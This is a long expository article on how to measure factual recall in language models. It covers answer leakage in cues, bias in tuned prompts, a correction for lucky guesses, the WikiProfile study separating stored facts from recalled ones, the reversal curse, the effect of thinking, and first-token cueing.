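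*NameBERT* (2026) offers a little evidence on guesses where the answer is a name, from the 1,041 SimpleQA questions that ask for a person. The mix of nationalities among GPT-4o's wrong names, as judged by a classifier, was close to the mix among the right ones. This is consistent with the model inferring roughly what kind of name to expect and then picking one, but similar overall mixes don't show that each wrong name fit its own question.

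### Cues that contain the answer

A background paragraph often states the answer outright, which is called answer leakage. Cao and colleagues put the first paragraph of a retrieved Wikipedia article before each LAMA question, and accuracy rose from 30.4% to 41.4%. They then split the questions by whether the paragraph contained the answer.

| Paragraph | Share of questions | Without paragraph | With paragraph |
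|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the answer | 45.3% | 34.8% | 64.1% |
| Does not contain it | 54.7% | 25.4% | 23.3% |

The whole gain came from the paragraphs that contained the answer. Blanking out the answer removed only about half of the gain, leaving overall accuracy at 35.7%. Most of the remaining gain came from questions where BERT could fill in the blanked word from the rest of the paragraph. Accuracy rose by 21 points on those questions and by 7 on the others.

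Cao and colleagues call this implicit leakage, meaning that the rest of the paragraph gives the answer away. BERT could also have filled in the blank because it had stored the fact and the paragraph helped BERT recall it. Without any paragraph, BERT was right on 39.6% of the questions where it could fill in the blank and on 28.8% of the rest. This fits the second explanation at least as well as the first, and blanking out the answer can't show which is right.

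A cue can also narrow the answer down without stating it. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tested models on passages that name only the family a disease belongs to, such as hyperlipidemia when the right answer is familial hyperlipidemia. The multiple-choice questions included an option to say that there was not enough information. Qwen2.5 7B chose that option 83.8% of the time when the passage mentioned neither the disease nor its family, and 55.3% of the time when the passage named the family. Many of the extra answers were wrong. With the family named, 59.4% of the model's attempted answers were correct, and two other models of similar size did worse.

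Those figures compare different questions, so Rayeed and colleagues also took 130 questions whose passage named the disease and made two versions of each. In one they replaced the disease with its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned it. Models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often with the first version than with the second. The family name must have prompted the extra guesses, because nothing else about the question had changed. This isn't a test of recall, since the models had a passage to read, but a vague hint in a closed-book question could well have the same effect. The answer format probably matters a lot, though. When the researchers removed the options and let the models write their own answers, no model got the exact disease from a passage that named only the family.

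### Prompts tuned on other facts

Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts on one set of facts and tested them on another. The two sets share statistical patterns, which can help in guessing the test answers even though one person's birthplace, such as Dante's, doesn't reveal another's, such as John Donne's. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, fitted two simple programs, neither of which used a language model, to a set of training facts. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other also used the words in the subject's name and scored 24.6%. It had learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

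Prompts can pick up the same patterns. Zhong and colleagues introduced OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a template with vectors of numbers and adjusts these, but not BERT's own parameters, until BERT gives the right answers on training facts. OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA, compared with 31.1% for the manual prompts. As a control, they tuned OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random parameters, which can't have stored any facts. On a slightly smaller set of questions, it still scored 19.9% with the random model, compared with 50.8% with the real BERT. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for ordinary words, scored 0.0% with the random model.

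That zero doesn't show that AutoPrompt avoids such tricks, because a random model is difficult to tune and the control can miss tricks that work on a trained one. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt had found prompts for six relations that returned the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", gave "bishop" for every person in the test. Even a tiny edit can push a model toward a common answer. One of Jiang and colleagues' prompts differs from the manual "x has the position of y" only by an added "a". With that change, BERT's share of "bishop" answers rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, where the true share was 27.3%, and its accuracy on the relation rose from 8.0% to 16.1%.

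To estimate how much of each gain was real, Zhong and colleagues sorted the facts into easy and hard. A fact was easy if at least one of three models without BERT's stored knowledge could predict it from the training facts.

| Facts | Manual prompts | Jiang and colleagues' prompts | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
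| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt beat the manual prompts by 34 points on the easy facts and by 9 on the hard ones. It probably helped BERT recall some facts, but far fewer than the overall gain suggests. Some hard facts may also be predictable in ways the three models missed. Few people still tune prompts this way for recall tests, but trying twenty wordings and keeping the one with the best score carries a milder form of the same risk.

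### Sorting answers into recall, heuristics and guesswork

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) combined several of these controls to sort the predictions of GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. They treated a prediction as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of a query, and counted the rest as guesswork. To collect heuristic answers, which rest on a surface pattern, they asked about invented people. A model can't have stored facts about someone who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must come from the name or the wording.

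To count as exact recall, a prediction had to be confident, correct and about an entity popular enough on Wikipedia that the model had probably memorised the fact. It also had to pass filters for prompt bias, name bias and overlap between name and answer. Only 191 facts met these conditions for GPT-2 XL, and about 600 did for each Llama 2 model. The researchers set strict thresholds to get clean examples, so these counts aren't estimates of how many facts the models have memorised.

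Saynova and colleagues found a more worrying problem in an existing dataset of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which other researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They found that 510 of the completions probably depended on heuristics and that 365 concerned entities so obscure that the model probably hadn't memorised them. But their filters detect only that a heuristic was available, and Saynova and colleagues say that some questionable cases got through.

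A different kind of filter works for questions that require two facts in a row. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) drops questions where the starting entity and the final answer appear together in training documents, as well as yes/no comparisons, where guessing is hard to rule out. Filtering by co-occurrence can't work for single facts, because a document that states the fact usually mentions both the entity and the answer.

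### The guess correction

Suppose a model recalls a share $k$ of the facts in a test and is right by guessing on a share $g$ of the rest. Its accuracy $A$ is then

$$A = k + (1-k)g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{A-g}{1-g}$$

Let $k$ be 0.40, and let a cue raise $g$ from 0.05 to 0.25.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right through recall | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Right through guessing | 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
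| Accuracy | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Accuracy rises by 12 points, but the model recalls nothing new. A tester who assumed that $g$ was still 0.05 with the cue would get $k = 0.53$ and wrongly conclude that the cue had helped the model recall many more stored facts.

The correction is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions. Rayeed and colleagues had Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, choose among five diseases for 1,800 drug facts, without giving it a passage to read. It was right on 46% of the facts that the drug's Wikipedia article states and on 25% of the facts that the article doesn't state. If a guess has one chance in five of being right, these scores correspond to $k = 0.32$ and $k = 0.06$. About three quarters of the right answers on the unstated facts would then be lucky guesses.

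The formula assumes that a model always answers correctly when it recalls the fact, that bias never overrides recall, and that there is a single guess rate. Suppose a test has two equally large relations. In one, the model recalls 80% of the facts and guesses half of the rest correctly, and in the other it gets nothing right. Average accuracy is 0.45 and the average guess rate is 0.25, which gives $k = 0.27$, though the model recalls 40% of the facts. Calculating $k$ for each relation before averaging avoids this error, but the same error can still occur when guess rates vary within a relation.

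If the model can decline to answer, $g$ is how often it attempts a question it can't recall, multiplied by how often such an attempt succeeds. In the example above, if half of these attempts succeed with or without the cue, a cue that raises the attempt rate from 10% to 50% would raise $g$ from 0.05 to 0.25 without making the guesses more accurate. Any corrected score should therefore be reported with the coverage figures.

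For open questions, $g$ is hard to estimate. The constant guess is a poor estimate because a model may not have learned which answer is most common in the test. On LAMA-UHN, always guessing the most common answers scores 23.8%, while BERT-base with manual prompts scores 21.8%, so using 23.8% as $g$ makes $k$ negative. The prompt-only baseline is better because it comes from the model, but it can be too high or too low.

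The baseline deletes the name from the question, so it will be too low if the name helps make the answer guessable. It may also be too low for chat models, which can respond to a question without a name by requesting clarification. The baseline counts that response as a failure, although the same model might guess if the question included a name.

The baseline will be too high if the rest of the prompt lets the model recall the fact. A model that has stored the date of Oasis's first gig could identify "the band" from "14 August 1991" and answer correctly, and the baseline would include this as a correct guess. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) has a related problem with questions about documents. Six frontier models had to answer without seeing the documents, and were told to guess if unsure. They were right on more than half of the yes/no and other two-way questions, because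 they could already recall some of the answers. The baseline is also too high if the facts a model fails to recall tend to have unusual answers, which seems likely.

On Xu and colleagues' version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 49.4%, 12.3 points more than the manual prompts, and its prompt-only baseline was 16.5%. The guess correction gives $k = 0.39$ for OptiPrompt and 0.34 for the manual prompts, which reduces the difference to about 6 points. Xu and colleagues' own correction, applied to the model's internal representations, reduced it to under 2 points. Both corrections indicate that most of OptiPrompt's advantage was bias, but they give different estimates of how much was left.

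A tester could also measure $g$ on a model that never learned the facts. The models trained on anonymised text in *Knowledgeless Language Models* scored between 0.7% and 3.9% on LAMA, well below the 22.0% for always giving the most common answer. The training had apparently removed the useful associations along with the facts, so these scores would make $g$ too low for an ordinary model. Invented names may be the best compromise, because they can keep the hint in the original name without naming a real person the model may have learned about. For example, a tester could replace Daniel Ceccaldi with a made-up person whose name sounds just as Italian, and grade the response against the real actor's native language.

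### Mismatched cues

A tester can also avoid estimating $g$ by making the cue point to a wrong answer. In a mismatched-cue control, the model gets the same question twice, once with a cue that suggests the right answer and once with a similar cue that suggests a different one. The model will change its answer if it relies on the cue, but should keep it if it recalls the fact. Ceccaldi is a natural example because his name suggests Italian, but the correct answer is French. The same design works for first-token cues if the tester starts the response with the first token of a wrong answer. A blank image is closer to removing the subject than to giving a mismatched cue.

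Recording which wrong answer the model gives helps identify the cause of the error. If it answers "Italian" for Ceccaldi, the name is the likely cause, but "Albanian", BERT's answer for the French actress Orane Demazis, is harder to explain. The test also needs a version with no cue. Without it, a difference between the results with matching and mismatched cues could mean that the matching cue helped or that the mismatched one hurt.

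When a model answers correctly despite a mismatched cue, that is fairly good evidence of recall, because the cue can't have supplied the answer. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because a model can follow a false statement in the prompt even when it has stored the right answer, as Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment with capitals showed.

For the same reason, an answer that a heuristic can explain doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. BERT may have called Jean Marais a French speaker because of his name, because it had learned this about him, or for both reasons. LAMA-UHN drops him in every case, so it will also drop facts that BERT has learned. Zhong and colleagues make a similar point about their own easy facts, since their analysis can't identify which strategy produced a particular answer. Even when an answer clearly came from a heuristic, the model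 may still have learned the fact. In the Albanian examples, BERT gave the reference answer once Xu and colleagues had removed the bias.

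## Prompting with the source passage to separate stored facts from recalled ones

Prompt-only baselines and mismatched cues help identify right answers that a model guessed. They help less with wrong answers, which can come from a missing fact or from a failure to recall a stored one. Calderon and colleagues try to tell these cases apart by prompting the model with the Wikipedia passage that states the fact, cut off just before the answer. This is the strongest cue that doesn't contain the answer. If the model completes the passage correctly but misses ordinary questions about the same fact, they conclude that it stored the fact but failed to recall it.

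### The definitions and the five profiles

Each fact comes with two prompts that include the passage. One stops mid-sentence, and the model has to complete it, in the Oasis example with the name of the club. The other replaces the unfinished sentence with a question, because a chat model may continue a sentence sensibly without naming the club. Four more questions come without the passage. Two ask for the club (direct questions) and two for the band (reverse questions). Each pair has one question close to Wikipedia's wording and one in a conversational style.

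The model answers each prompt eight times, and a judge model labels the responses. If $c_q$ responses to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

This is accuracy on attempted questions, applied to a single question. It excludes refusals and answers at a different level of detail, so a question with one right answer and seven refusals would get a perfect score. Such responses make up under 5% of the total, so excluding them has little effect.

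Let $E_f$ be the two passage prompts for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ the four questions without the passage. The definitions are then

$$\text{encoded:}\ \ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known:}\ \ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A model encodes a fact if at least one passage prompt gets the right answer most of the time, and knows it if all four questions do. Calderon and colleagues chose different rules deliberately. They argue that one success in any context is enough to show that the fact is stored, while a model that knows a fact should be able to give it whatever the phrasing or direction of the question.

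The model also answers each of the four questions with and without thinking. Thinking is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer, either because of its training or because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The passage prompts always run without thinking, because a model that can reason about the passage might work out an answer it had not stored. The results give five profiles, shown here for the Oasis fact.

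| Profile | Names the club when given the passage | Answers all four questions without thinking | Answers all four questions with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

A model could also fail with the passage but still answer all four questions without thinking. This happened for at most 0.5% of facts in any model, and Calderon and colleagues exclude these cases as probable noise. Their rarity is mildly reassuring, because there should have been more of them if the passage test often missed stored facts.

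### Building WikiProfile

WikiProfile starts from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out names and terms that could serve as answers. A candidate qualified only if the text before it allowed a single right answer that would not change over time and that a reader could not easily guess. Further checks by the same model cut 33,709 candidates to 12,031, from which Calderon and colleagues drew a balanced sample of 5,000.

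Gemini then wrote the questions, revised them, and answered them using Google Search to find any with more than one answer. One rejected question was enough to remove the whole fact. The check that removed the most facts, almost a third of those that reached it, tested whether the direct and reverse questions formed a valid and non-trivial pair. The researchers also read the 237 facts with at least one question that four strong models all got wrong, and removed 43 of them. That left 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six described above and multiple-choice versions of the four without the passage.

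They ran 13 models with and without thinking and collected about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and filtered the questions, graded the responses, and was one of the models tested. This seems to have done little harm to the grading, since a judge based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of 4,160 sampled responses.

### How much the models store and recall

The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models. Gemma 3 is a family of small open models from Google.

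| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

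GPT-5 encodes about 95% of the facts in the benchmark and Gemini-3-Pro about 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 encodes but fails to recall 34% of all the facts, and Gemini-3-Pro 26%. With thinking, these shares fall to 12% and 11%. On this measure, the two models have stored most of the facts they get wrong.

Newer models don't always encode or recall more facts. GPT-5.2 encodes and recalls fewer of the facts than GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 recalls more of them directly than either. GPT-5's direct recall may be low partly because the researchers had to set its thinking effort to zero, an unusual mode for it, whereas GPT-4.1 was built to answer without thinking.

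In Calderon and colleagues' results for the Gemma 3 models, the share of encoded facts that a model recalls directly rises with size, from 6% at 1 billion parameters to 24% at 4 billion, 37% at 12 billion and 47% at 27 billion. This is evidence against their conclusion that scaling increases what a model stores without necessarily improving recall. Recall failures do rise from 13% of all facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 32% in the 27-billion one, but the larger model encodes five times as many facts and so has many more that it could fail to recall. Recall failures make up a growing share of errors mainly because encoding failures become rare.

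### Rare facts

Models invented references when Smith and colleagues tested them, but this did not show whether models store rare facts at all. WikiProfile offers some evidence, because researchers can use it to compare facts from the most-viewed fifth of its pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| GPT-5 | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 98.4% | 90.7% |
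| Encoded facts recalled directly | 77.8% | 52.9% |

Multiplying the two rows shows that GPT-5 directly recalls about 77% of all facts from popular pages and 48% from rare ones, a difference of 29 points. If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones and still recalled 52.9% of them, the difference would shrink by only about 4 points, so almost all of it comes from recall. Both Gemini-3 models show the same pattern, with a gap of about 21 points in recall and 5 points or less in encoding. In the three smallest Gemma 3 models, the encoding gap is larger than the recall gap (24.5 points against 15.1 at 4 billion parameters), so the older explanation that small models lack the capacity to store rare facts still seems to account for a good part of their problem.

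Page views are a rough stand-in for how often a fact appeared in training. Developers are also likely to include even obscure Wikipedia pages in training data. Training data may cover the topics that Smith and colleagues tested, those with a few dozen scholarly works, much less well, so the Wikipedia result doesn't show that models store nearly everything obscure.

### Reverse questions and multiple choice

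Berglund and colleagues (2024) documented the reversal curse, in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer when asked which thing is B. A common explanation is that the model learned the association in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues propose instead that the model stores both directions but has trouble recalling the second. As evidence, they compare free answers with multiple choice, which tests recognition. The results here are for GPT-5 without thinking, on facts it encodes, and a fact counts only if the model passes on both phrasings.

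| GPT-5 | Direct | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | 83.0% | 74.0% |
| Multiple choice | 86.0% | 90.7% |

Nearly all of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones in free answers, but nine did better on them in multiple choice. Random guessing can't explain the multiple-choice result, because the order of the options changed between attempts, and a model picking at random from four options would get more than half of eight attempts right only about 3% of the time.

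But the comparison doesn't show that models store the reverse direction. Suppose a model can recall the Boardwalk when given Oasis, but not the reverse. Asked in free form which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, it has no band name to start from. If Oasis is among the options, the model can recall the club from that name and match it to the question. The options turn a reverse question into several direct ones, so a model with one-way associations would produce the same pattern. In an August 2026 summary, Calderon and colleagues repeated that the reversal curse is a recall problem. They may be right, but recognition is weak evidence for it.

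The wrong options may also be easier to rule out in reverse questions. One of the paper's examples asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and offers Friends Again as an option, although the wording of the question excludes it. In the direct version, which asks for the bassist, two of the three wrong options are other members of the right band. Plausible wrong options can cancel the benefit of seeing the correct answer listed. GPT-4.1 scored 85.1% on direct questions in multiple choice, slightly below its 85.9% in free answers.

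Some reverse questions also include an extra clue. "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has many answers, so the pipeline added the director, Paola Cortellesi. A model that knows only that Cortellesi directed *There's Still Tomorrow* can then answer without knowing where the film premiered. Clues like this should make reverse questions easier, so the true disadvantage of asking in reverse could be larger than 9 points.

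### Whether the passage gives the answer away

The central claim fails if a model can complete the passage without having stored the fact. Cao and colleagues suspected that the paragraphs they gave BERT implicitly leaked the answers. WikiProfile's passages never contain the answer before the point where they are cut off, and its pipeline rejected answers that looked easy to guess. Turning off thinking rules out written reasoning, but a model can still make an educated guess in a single step.

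Some guessable answers probably got through. One of the paper's examples of a suitably complex fact is the condition that stopped Erika Nordby's heart for two hours before she was revived. Someone who had never heard of her could reasonably guess hypothermia, because people recover from few other conditions after so long, and the passage would make the guess easier. By contrast, nothing in the paragraph about the band Love and Money suggests that its bassist was called Bobby Paterson.

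Gemma 3 1B was given the same passages and encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't reveal the answers to every fluent model. But larger models guess better, and GPT-5 could have guessed many more. The filters don't measure the relevant guess rate, which is the share of unstored facts that GPT-5 could get right from the passage.

GPT-5 failed about 5% of the facts even with the passage. If it had guessed correctly on half of the facts it hadn't stored, lucky guesses would account for another 5%, and the true share of stored facts would be about 90%. If all these guesses failed on the plain questions, the share of facts that GPT-5 stored but didn't recall directly would be 29% instead of 34%. For lucky guesses to explain the full 34%, GPT-5 would have to guess correctly on about 88% of the facts it hadn't stored, which is hard to believe after all the filtering.

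The smaller figure is less robust. With the same guess rate of one half, the share of facts that GPT-5 stored but could not recall even with thinking would fall from 12% to about 7%. The finding on rare pages is more robust, because the gap in direct recall of stored facts would shrink only from 25 points to 20. After the correction, encoding would be 81% for rare pages and 97% for popular ones, and direct recall would be 59% and 79%.

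A direct measurement would be better than any of these assumptions. A tester could replace the names in each passage with invented ones, as in the Daniel Ceccaldi example, and count how often the model still completes the sentence with the original answer. That would measure how often the model can guess the answer from the rest of the text, though it would miss any clues in the real names.

### What the two rules add to the gap

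It is easier to pass one prompt out of two than four out of four. Even if the passage gave no help at all, the two rules would classify some facts as encoded but not known. Suppose that a model answers every prompt about a fact correctly with the same probability, whether or not the prompt includes the passage. With eight attempts at each prompt, the rules would give these results:

| Probability of a right answer | Chance that the fact counts as encoded | Chance that it counts as known |
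|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 96% | 42% |
| 0.8 | over 99% | 79% |
| 0.9 | over 99% | 98% |

A fact in the middle rows will often look like a recall failure even though the passage made no difference. The eight attempts don't solve this. Calderon and colleagues checked that eight responses are enough to estimate the overall share of facts that pass a given prompt to within half a point, but many individual facts could still change category if they ran the test again, even if the overall share stayed stable.

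They repeated the analysis with five other thresholds, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts at 0.99, which means that every gradable response to one of the passage prompts was right. If the probability of a correct answer were 0.7, this would happen only about 11% of the time. For most facts, then, the strongest models are almost always right when they have the passage, and a failure on the plain questions reflects a real difference between the prompts. Stricter thresholds also made recall failures a larger share of the errors, as expected when the rule requires four passes.

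The size of the gap still depends heavily on the four-question rule. GPT-5 recalled about 65% of its encoded facts on all four questions, but 83% on the two direct ones. The direct questions are the closer comparison because they have the same answer as the passage prompts. On those questions, GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of encoded facts, about half the 35% under the full rule. For 52% of the encoded facts that GPT-5 failed to recall under the full rule, it failed only in the reverse direction. These are recall failures only if the model stores the association in both directions, which the passage test doesn't measure.

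Calderon and colleagues checked whether choosing facts by a test with the same answer as the direct questions favoured those questions. When they repeated the analysis on all facts, encoded or not, models still did worse on reverse questions in free answers. The gap remained when they compared people with people and places with places, so different kinds of answer don't fully explain it.

Faulty questions can also cause false recall failures, since one among the four is enough to make a known fact look unknown. In a sample of 50 facts that three of four strong models had got wrong, the researchers found three errors. At that rate, faulty questions would account for only a small part of the failures.

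### What thinking recovers

GPT-5 recalled 64% of the facts that it encoded but did not know directly once it could think before answering. Models trained to think recalled between 40% and 65% of such facts. Thinking helped much less with facts that the models didn't encode. They recovered roughly 5–20% of these, and GPT-5 recovered about 17 of some 100.

Thinking could produce such gains in three ways. It could make the responses more varied, so that the model reaches the right answer by luck more often. It could let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it could help the model recall the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues favour this last explanation.

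More varied responses are unlikely to be the main cause. They would help under pass@k, which requires only one correct response, but much less under a rule that requires most responses to be correct. The models trained to think also answered more consistently when they did so, with a higher proportion of correct responses to the same question.

Some facts may also have passed on a second try without any thinking. If a model has a 0.7 probability of answering each question about a fact correctly, the fact fails the four-question test 58% of the time and has a 42% chance of passing when the test is repeated. Chance would also move some facts from known to unknown. Calderon and colleagues count any fact that a model knows in either condition and say that this only slightly overstates performance with thinking, so few facts can have moved that way. Repeating the test without thinking would give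 a firmer estimate.

Inference is harder to exclude. Each question needs only one fact, so a model shouldn't have to combine several, but it can still eliminate candidate answers or make an educated guess. The low recovery rate for facts that the models don't encode is only weak evidence against inference. As the paper concedes, a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Facts that fail the passage test are probably harder in other ways too, so any method might recover fewer of them.

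*Thinking to Recall* identifies two ways that thinking could help with simple questions. Extra tokens give the model more computation before it has to answer, whatever those tokens say. The model may also write down related facts that make the right answer more likely, in effect producing its own version of the source passage. However, reasoning that included invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer, and favouring reasoning whose factual statements were all correct raised accuracy. A false fact that the model writes can therefore mislead it in much the same way as a false detail from a user.

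Thinking helps most where recall without it is weakest. On encoded facts, it raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It also narrowed the gap in recall between popular and rare pages for eight of the 13 models, but not for GPT-4.1-mini or the Gemma 3 models. None of those five was trained to think before answering, and prompting a small model to reason step by step may not be an adequate substitute.

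The recall failures that remain with thinking may not be permanent either. WikiProfile ran the thinking models on their default settings, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that such models don't reason their best by default when recalling facts. Telling them explicitly to think step by step, which they don't need for mathematics or coding, improved their answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Training that rewarded correct answers also improved their recall. The 11–12% is therefore best read as what two models missed on one setting, and other prompts or further training might recover some of it.

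### The effect of phrasing and the choice of Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions close to Wikipedia's wording and conversational ones. They ran 104 comparisons, covering every model with and without thinking, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. This seems to conflict with the large effects of wording that Jiang and colleagues found in BERT, and with the 95-point effect of phrasing that Fouilhé and colleagues found when the prompt contained a false statement.

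The findings conflict less than they seem to. Both versions of a WikiProfile question are clear, carry the same information and name the same entity, and neither includes a false statement that contradicts the stored answer. The tests also compare average scores, so they would miss changes that cancel out, and Nishida and colleagues found changes in both directions with aliases. Because the correction was so strict, the tests could also have missed a small average effect.

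The restriction to Wikipedia probably matters more. The passage test works only if the passage resembles text in the model's training data, and the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia page very likely does. Developers are also likely to favour this text, and other websites copy it. Encoding rates of 95–98% for these paragraphs don't show how much a model stores from local newspapers or technical manuals.

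The pipeline is automatic, and profiling a leading model costs about $500, so other researchers could apply it to other text. For most other sources, however, they could not be sure that the model was trained on the passage. A model that had learned the fact from a differently worded source might then fail to complete the passage, and the test would count a stored fact as missing.

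## Supplying the first token of the answer

The passage test needs a text that the model very probably saw in training. A tester without such a text can instead give the model just the first token of the answer, a method Sok and colleagues call First-Token Cueing. It works on any question with a short reference answer. But lucky guesses are a more serious problem with this method because the cue is part of the answer, whereas Calderon and colleagues' passages stopped before the answer began.

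### How the cue works

The model first answers the question using greedy decoding, from a prompt that contains an instruction to give only the exact answer, five worked examples and the question. Sok and colleagues then split the reference answer with the model's own tokenizer, put the first token at the start of the response and let the model write the rest. A judge model grades the token and the continuation together. If a wrong answer becomes right, they call the error "cue-recoverable", a term that leaves open whether the model had stored the fact.

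The hint has to match the way the model would write the answer. A first letter can reveal less than a first token, which may be a whole word, but when Llama-3.1 8B was given only the letter, its accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points. The model doesn't normally spell names letter by letter, so a lone "G" could push it away from George Carlin and toward Gore Vidal, whose name it does begin with a separate "G".

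They chose the first token because models are least certain there. Their measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens:

$$H_t = -\sum_{w} P(w \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\,\log P(w \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

When Llama-3.1 8B answered TriviaQA questions, entropy peaked at the first token and then dropped sharply. Some drop is inevitable, since the start of a name limits how it can end. But the first token's entropy separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, and much better than the entropy of the second or third token. So most of the measurable uncertainty about an answer is already present when the model picks its first token.

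### The tip-of-the-tongue comparison

The idea of supplying the first token comes from research on people who feel sure they know a word but can't produce it. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, Brown and McNeill (1966) describe how one of them tried to remember the name of a relative's street. Congress, Corinth and Concord came to mind, but the name was Cornish. Brown (1991) reports in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* that this happens to people about once a week. They can often give the first letter, and they find the word about half the time while the feeling lasts.

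*Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences* (James and Burke, 2000) tested whether hearing part of a word helps people recall it. In the study, 36 people were asked general-knowledge questions with uncommon one-word answers. Anyone who could not answer read ten words aloud, supposedly to rate how hard they were to pronounce, and then tried the question again. For half of the questions, five of the ten words shared sounds with the answer, as "truncate" does with "abdicate". The table shows how often people then found the answer.

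| First response | Some words shared sounds with the answer | No words shared sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tip of the tongue, young adults | 69.7% | 47.5% |
| Tip of the tongue, older adults | 73.6% | 57.8% |
| Don't know, young adults | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Don't know, older adults | 7.3% | 8.4% |

The related words helped people who felt that they knew the answer, but not people who said they didn't, as one would expect from a cue that restores access to a stored word. James and Burke got this result by making the answer very hard to guess from the cue. Nothing indicated that any of the words were related to the answer, and the sounds they shared with it were mostly not at its beginning. One participant noticed a connection once, after remembering the answer, but nobody reported using the words as hints. In an earlier experiment by Kozlowski, people knew that the cue word sometimes rhymed with the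 answer. That cue helped just as much when they didn't know the answer, probably because they used the rhyme to guess.

First-Token Cueing resembles Kozlowski's rhyme more than James and Burke's word lists, because it openly gives the model a hint about the answer. Sok and colleagues present the human research as an analogy and don't claim that models and people share a mechanism. Still, the human results suggest testing the cue on facts the model never learned. If the cue only restores access to stored facts, it should help little with these.

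Sok and colleagues also draw on encoding specificity, the hypothesis that a cue works if it matches how a person stored the memory. In *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, Thomson and Tulving (1970) showed people words next to weakly related cue words, and the same cues later greatly improved recall. Someone who studied "cold" next to "ground" might remember it better when shown "ground". On this hypothesis, it doesn't matter how strongly a cue suggests the word in other settings. This seems to describe the source passage, which restores the context of learning, better than it describes a first token. Sok and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that a cue helps more the more it specifies the target, but specifying more of the answer also makes it easier to guess.

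### Results on 16 open models

Sok and colleagues tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1/3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. The table shows results for five of them on three English question sets: TriviaQA, WebQuestions and an open version of Natural Questions.

| Model | Errors without the cue | Errors corrected by the cue | Right answers spoiled by the cue |
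|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10,875 of 11,593 | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3,856 of 11,593 | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4,628 of 12,253 | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 3,058 of 12,253 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 4,006 of 12,411 | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Supplying the first token corrected between 20% and 50% of the errors in every model, and between 40% and 50% in all but the three weakest. For Llama-3.1 8B, this raised overall accuracy from about 62% to 76%. Larger models made fewer errors, but the cue corrected a similar share of them.

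All these figures exclude one-token answers, where the cue is the whole answer. Even with that cue, models got 7–14% of those questions wrong, partly because they kept writing, as when Llama-3.1 8B turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River". The same thing can happen with longer answers. About 19% of Llama-3.1 70B's errors stayed wrong even when the response began with the full reference answer, so no cue of this kind could have corrected all of the model's errors.

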